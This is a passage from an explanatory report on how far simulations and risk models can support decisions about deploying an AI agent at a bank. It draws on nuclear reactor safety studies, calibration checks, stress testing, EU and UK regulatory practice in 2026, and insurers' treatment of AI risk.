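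The correction matters only when the model's estimate is very low. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can't change the bank's 4.3% probability of a failure and a suspension by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The bank's 1 in 10,000 chance of needing a rescue could change much more. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a rescue would then have a probability of 1%, the total probability of a rescue is about 1 in 1,700. Importance sampling can estimate the original figure to within 10%, but that precision helps little when the figure may be six times too low.

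Serious flaws are common enough to matter when estimating risk. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Audits of working spreadsheets, which many companies use for risk models, found errors in about 88% of them. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an estimate's theory, model and calculations separately. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

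The main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a later collider, because nobody can be that sure an argument is correct.

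A flawed model can overestimate or underestimate a risk, but when its estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Further arguments can shrink the possibility of error if they are independent, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this possibility never goes away. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is as hard to achieve here as it is for safeguards, because two arguments that rely on the same data can share a flaw.

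The argument might also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about AI, that imagining a large enough disaster could justify banning anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. How well this answers the objection depends on how credible those claims are.

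The most serious difficulty is estimating the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. In the one-in-a-million example, the total probability is 1.1 in a million if that estimate is 0.01%, 11 in a million if it is 1%, and 501 in a million if it is 50%. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. A sensible starting point is the probability one would have assigned without the argument, since a flawed argument gives little reason to change it.

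A safety case can also be flawed without hiding any danger. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied too heavily on the Earth's survival as evidence, since nobody would be around to observe a world where the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate a replacement for a very small probability, even though it gives good reason to distrust one.

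### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power offers a historical test, because engineers began listing possible reactor accidents decades ago and reactors have since run long enough to check their predictions. Bartel describes how General Electric set out in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster from chains of small malfunctions, but found that it could not imagine all the paths to failure. In the 1960s a contractor estimated the annual probability of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, recognised that these figures were far too optimistic, largely because of common causes.

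In 1972 the commission tried again with a much larger project. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the American Nuclear Society, quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The resulting Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in 1975. More than 50 people had worked on it for three years, using fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of each accident sequence they considered important.

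The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had greatly understated the error bounds. The study had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. It had also increased the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10% of the probability of the neighbouring categories. This arbitrary addition made up most of the result for categories that had a low probability of their own. A leak term added without a reason for its size can distort a small probability in the same way.

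The reviewers held that no list of accident sequences can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that the omitted sequences matter only if together they add substantially to the risk. They disagreed about how much risk those sequences added. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because no one had found a new sequence that doubled the estimate and several hundred reactor-years had passed without a core melt. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The group as a whole endorsed the method and wanted the NRC to use it more widely, though one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could establish a very low probability of a core melt with much confidence.

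The industry's side disputed parts of this verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars 13 times too small, which supports the criticism that the study was overconfident. *WASH-1400* (1981), a later comparison with operating experience, reports an industry research institute's milder view that the study had perhaps understated the error bounds, but not necessarily by much.

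### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, while the control panel indicated it was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

The study got a surprising amount right. According to Bartel, it found that small leaks of cooling water mattered more than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated, and it predicted that the containment building would hold in most of the radioactive material. But it did not list a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turn off the pumps, and it analysed a different reactor design. Pigford, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, maintained in *Supplemental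 View* that experts had already analysed and predicted this type of accident.

Whether Three Mile Island was on the list depends on how detailed the list had to be. The accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found this consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that size, but one accident is weak evidence either way.

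The more serious problem was that the NRC had done too little about the risks on the list, and a better probability estimate would not have fixed that. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks and human error were important.

### Predicted and observed accidents

By 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that risk studies typically put an existing reactor's chance of core damage between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The paper counts three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. The table treats Fukushima as one accident, because its reactors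 did not fail independently, and gives the chance of at least three accidents if each prediction were correct.

| Predicted probability of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (existing reactors, high end) | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (existing reactors, low end) | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2 million (a new Westinghouse design) | 0.008 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

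The record is compatible with the most cautious predictions for existing reactors, but not with the lower ones. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reaches a much harsher conclusion. Raju counts eight reactors with core damage, including partial meltdowns in France and East Germany, or six accidents if Fukushima counts once. Even with six, the probability that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 in 10²⁴. But that rate was predicted for a new design, and the accidents happened at older reactors, for which the industry had predicted much higher rates. Although Raju allows for steady improvements in safety, the accidents don't directly test the prediction for the new design.

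Raju's longer list is evidence against the cautious predictions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the probability of six or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be only about 0.5%. Whether the record contradicts those predictions therefore depends on whether a small meltdown counts as core damage. Pooling many decades is also questionable, because Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the number of accidents costing over $20m, relative to the number of reactors, has fallen since the 1970s.

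The predictions were less accurate on severity. Sornette and colleagues compared the loss curve from the older risk studies with 99 actual events and found that the studies had underestimated the frequency of losses above $1bn by a factor of about 100.

Fukushima suggests why. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the probability of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion. Actual risk studies make some allowance for common causes, but Sornette and colleagues say these studies treated each reactor separately and neglected cascades and the plant's surroundings.

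The dangers at Fukushima were foreseeable. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study identified a total loss of power as an important accident, and Bartel reports that an NRC study analysed earthquakes and floods in 1990. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that assessors miss because of blind spots in their methods, which seems to describe Fukushima better than "unknown unknown". Much of the nuclear industry's trouble came from leaving known dangers, and the links between them, out of its risk calculations.

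### Whether an incomplete list is worse than none

An incomplete model can mislead people who would otherwise have known they were guessing. Westinghouse put the probability of core damage in its new reactor at 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a figure given to three significant figures. In 1974 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Anyone can calculate poker odds because the contents of the deck are known, but a reactor estimate depends on a list of possible accidents that may be incomplete. Readers of the estimate can't see what the list omits, and extra detail makes the estimate look more reliable even if the list is no more complete.

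However, people discover unknown dangers by making lists. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks until the Reactor Safety Study analysed smaller ones. A list also lets people recognise when an incident is one they hadn't anticipated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten and the damage stays flat, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage could fit almost any outcome.

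The nuclear record supports both arguments, because they concern different uses of a model. The lists were a good guide to which accidents deserved attention, but the totals predicted poorly how often accidents would happen. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, find that risk studies are weakest at estimating the absolute level of risk, and recommend combining them with statistics from experience. Forty years earlier, Lewis and colleagues had similarly advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should still trace the accident sequences but state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify what they can't.

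Some safeguards also work against causes that nobody has listed. The containment building at Three Mile Island held even though the study had missed the exact sequence that melted the core. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs such guarantees too, but that current systems are too opaque to provide strong ones. The bank can still use simple limits, such as a fixed cap on payment size. The cap works whatever caused a wrong payment, but it would do nothing if the agent sent a customer's records to a stranger.

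## When a simulation should carry weight in a deployment decision

A simulation of AI deployment, like the nuclear risk studies, is likely to be more reliable for some purposes than for others, so how far a bank should rely on one depends on what it wants to use it for. There is also a more general argument for using even a rough model:

1. A decision to deploy implies some judgement of the risk.
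2. Other people can check a judgement that someone has made explicit.
3. Therefore even a rough model improves the decision.

The first premise is right, but it implies less than it seems to. If the bank deploys its agent, cares about the average result and accepts the model's other numbers, it is acting as if the probability of weak oversight were below about 23%, but it need not believe any particular figure. Some decisions also follow a rule instead of an estimate, such as never letting an agent make a payment the bank cannot reverse.

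The second premise is that people can check a model, which doesn't mean they will. An expected loss of $3.46m is less precise than it looks, because the calculation treats every input as exact. A manager who wants to deploy can also adjust the inputs. Lowering each of the four most influential ones by 6% turns the expected loss of $0.46m into a small profit, and no reviewer could show that the probability of weak oversight is 0.30 rather than 0.282. The bank can make this harder by having someone with no stake in the deployment choose the inputs and record them before anyone sees a result.

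Putting numbers on some harms can also lead people to overlook the harms that have none. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is for public bodies, lists morale and public trust among the impacts that teams cannot quantify, and tells teams to agree a score from 1 to 5 with experts. The bank could instead list such harms separately, beside the total. If a perfect audit finds strong oversight, deployment earns an average of $1.62m a year, and the directors can ask whether that is worth the damage to morale.

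The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. The analyst who simulated failure and suspension as independent events had an explicit model that anyone could check, and its results favoured deployment. A director with no model, who expected a failure to anger the regulator, would have made the better choice. The argument also needs the premise that the model's errors do less harm than those of the judgement it replaces. This is often plausible, because Touzet and colleagues are right that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs, and the bank has to weigh $3m of earnings against the risk. Even so, the argument supports building a model much more strongly than it supports following the model's results.

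### What each use requires

| Use | What has to be right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing scenarios | The events and the arrows between them | Incident reports, and people who know the system, its supervisors and the law |
| Ranking safeguards | The effect of each safeguard compared with the others | Trials of the safeguards, and a sound diagram |
| Comparing options | The difference in value between the options | Records of both, such as a pilot alongside existing staff |
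| Showing that risk is below a threshold | The absolute probability, including unlisted causes | A very long record, or firm limits on what the system can do |

An error that doesn't matter for one use of a simulation can lead to the wrong decision in another. In the earlier calculations, guaranteed full reporting to the regulator saves the bank an average of $1.67m a year, a filter that halves failures saves $1.53m, and a manual process that removes the extra cost of a suspension after a failure saves $1.29m. If the analyst's failure probabilities are twice the true ones, the true savings are half as large, but their order is the same. However, deploying without any of these safeguards then earns $1.07m instead of losing $0.46m, which makes deploying better than staying out.

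Rankings still depend on evidence about each safeguard. If the regulator suspends 20% rather than 10% of failed agents after a full report, guaranteed reporting saves only $1.20m and falls from first place to last.

A simulation needs the most evidence behind it when it is used to show that a risk falls below a threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual probability of a rescue is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 agent-years without a rescue. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could certify AI systems by comparing developers' risk estimates with thresholds set in advance, after independent experts have audited the models. An audit could catch mistakes and biased inputs, but it would not supply the missing operating record. The proposal is more convincing for risks with frequent events, such as fraud, than for rare catastrophes, where firm limits on the system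 would have to provide most of the protection.

### Checking a model against the world

The bank can check some of a model's forecasts within weeks. If the forecast is that 2% of payments will contain errors, 10,000 payments should contain about 200, and nearly always between 160 and 240 if errors are independent. Finding 300 would refute the forecast. The 9.5% annual probability of a serious failure is much harder to test. If it is correct, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure in ten years, and if the true probability is twice as high, there is still a 12% chance. Accurate forecasts of small errors don't confirm the 9.5% figure, because it also depends on a separate assumption about how small errors lead to serious failures.

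The bank can also test the experts who supply its probabilities. An expert is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Lawyers could estimate the chance of a particular outcome in each of 50 regulatory decisions due in the next few months. If they gave each outcome a 20% chance and 20 occurred instead of about ten, the bank should not accept their other estimates as stated.

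Calibration alone is not enough, because a lawyer who gives every case the average rate is well calibrated but can't tell one case from another. The Brier score, which penalises this, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a fifth of the cases have a 60% chance and the rest have a 10% chance, forecasting 20% for all of them scores 0.16 on average, while forecasting each case's true chance scores 0.12. Skill on ordinary cases may not carry over to an unprecedented one, such as a ban on AI payments.

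A third check is for two teams to build models separately from the same description. If only one team draws an arrow from Failure to Suspension, their results will differ by about $1m. That gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than either team's sampling error, and it shows them which arrow to discuss. Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence, as it was among the nine cybercrime models.

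### Deciding with fewer probabilities

A stress test estimates the effect of a severe but plausible event on an organisation, without estimating how likely the event is. The bank might suppose that its agent fails and the regulator suspends the agent while other banks are suspending theirs. Temporary staff would then be scarce, and the cost would rise from $60m to $90m. If the bank can absorb only $80m, it needs more capital or a smaller deployment. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with its own ruin and looks for events that could cause it. Neither test can establish whether the agent's earnings justify the risk, and both cover only events that somebody thought of.

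Probability intervals require somewhat more. The analyst gives each uncertain input a lowest and a highest value, without judging which values in between are more likely, and calculates the range of results. She can also use intervals when she doesn't know how events depend on each other. If she knows that failure has a probability of 0.095 and suspension 0.0611, but not how they are linked, the probability of both lies between 0 and 0.0611, and expected profit lies between −$1.01m and $0.83m. The profit range includes zero, so she has to learn something about the link before she can use the model to decide.

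The analyst can also work backwards from the decision. Writing w for the probability of weak oversight, the bank's expected profit is

$3m − $8.32m × w − $1.38m × (1 − w) = $1.62m − $6.94m × w

which is zero when w is 0.233. As with the ban on AI payments, the directors only need to agree on which side of the break-even point w lies. The toolkit's bands are too wide for this, because its "possible" band runs from 20% to 50% and includes both the break-even point and the bank's own estimate of 30%. The break-even point also moves with the other assumptions. It is 41% with the lenient regulator and 16% with the strict one, so a bank that puts w at 10% can deploy under either, while one that puts it at 30% needs to know which regulator it faces.

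Robust decision making, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, extends this to many assumptions at once. The analyst runs each option through a wide range of models, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and changes it to cope with them. The goal is an option that is acceptable in as many models as possible, even if it is the best in few of them.

The table applies this to the bank. The audit is right 80% of the time, and the bank deploys only after a favourable report. In the last column, the bank also caps the agent's payments, which reduces earnings to $2m and halves the cost of a failure, with or without a suspension. The bank always earns zero if it stays out.

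| Assumption | Deploy now | Audit first | Audit first and cap payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −$0.46m | $0.59m | $0.49m |
| Lenient regulator | $0.44m | $0.77m | $0.58m |
| Strict regulator | −$1.36m | $0.41m | $0.40m |
| Failure and suspension together cost twice as much | −$3.04m | −$0.18m | $0.10m |
| Probability of weak oversight is 0.60 | −$2.54m | −$0.12m | $0.08m |

The capped option is the only one that avoids an average loss in all five cases, although the cap looks like a waste of $0.10m a year with the original numbers. This is before paying for the audit, which would produce a loss in the last row if its price exceeded $0.08m.

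The result also depends on which cases the analyst tries. If the cost doubles and weak oversight has a probability of 0.60, the capped option loses $0.45m. With robust decision making, the directors still have to judge whether that combination is likely enough to worry about, but this is one specific question instead of a dozen estimates.

### Practice in 2026

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced general-purpose models write scenarios for each systemic risk, model them, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or simply a label such as "moderate". Developers may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for factors such as how accurate similar assessments have been.

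Under the code, developers must define what is acceptable for the main risks using tiers of model capability, and they may add risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and do not measure harm. A developer can therefore follow the code without basing any decision on a simulation. That flexibility seems reasonable for now because risk models provide poor support for claims about absolute risk, but it also makes different developers' estimates hard to compare.

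Before releasing an AI model, the developer must report its risk-modelling results, estimates and assumptions to the EU's AI Office. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This may be the code's most useful requirement, because those conditions are something like a break-even point, which a rough risk model can often provide.

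The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing against them on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations. The chapter covers AI models, not the systems that other companies build with them, so it would not apply to the bank's agent.

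Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, which neither was doing at the time. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that stress tests are valuable, particularly because the future of AI is so uncertain. The Bank was already adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might all react in the same way and worsen a market crisis.

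By November these plans were more definite. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 test of operational resilience will include a scenario involving frontier AI. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services. AI is also one option for the next exercise covering the entire financial system, but officials had decided nothing as of October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Regulators are well placed to run stress tests because they can see how many firms would fail together, which no single firm's simulation shows.

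Insurers must price risk, so the losses they refuse to cover are some evidence of what they think they cannot model. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers sell cover for specific problems. Since 2018, for example, Munich Re has insured against a decline in a model's performance. Others are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has published exclusions for claims arising from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has its own exclusion. These findings describe insurers' public positions, and a court might interpret a particular contract differently.

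The hardest losses to insure are those that start with a model provider. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers not to cover losses from such failures for now.

Insurers can also limit how much they pay. They usually set low limits for a new risk and raise them as claims data accumulate. AI may change too fast for this to work, since Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. They suggest using performance test results to set prices, and think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that low limits also give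 customers more reason to be careful.

Insurers' judgement cannot reliably replace a model, however. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

A deployment model that includes insurance also needs to include the policy's exclusions. Suppose the bank's policy pays $40m when a failure and a suspension coincide. Before the premium, the cover is worth 0.043 × $40m = $1.72m a year and makes deployment profitable by $1.26m. If a third of those failures start with the model provider and the policy excludes them, the cover is worth $1.15m and the profit falls to $0.69m. A premium of $1m would then make deployment unprofitable, and the bank would be uninsured in the years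 when other banks' agents were also failing.
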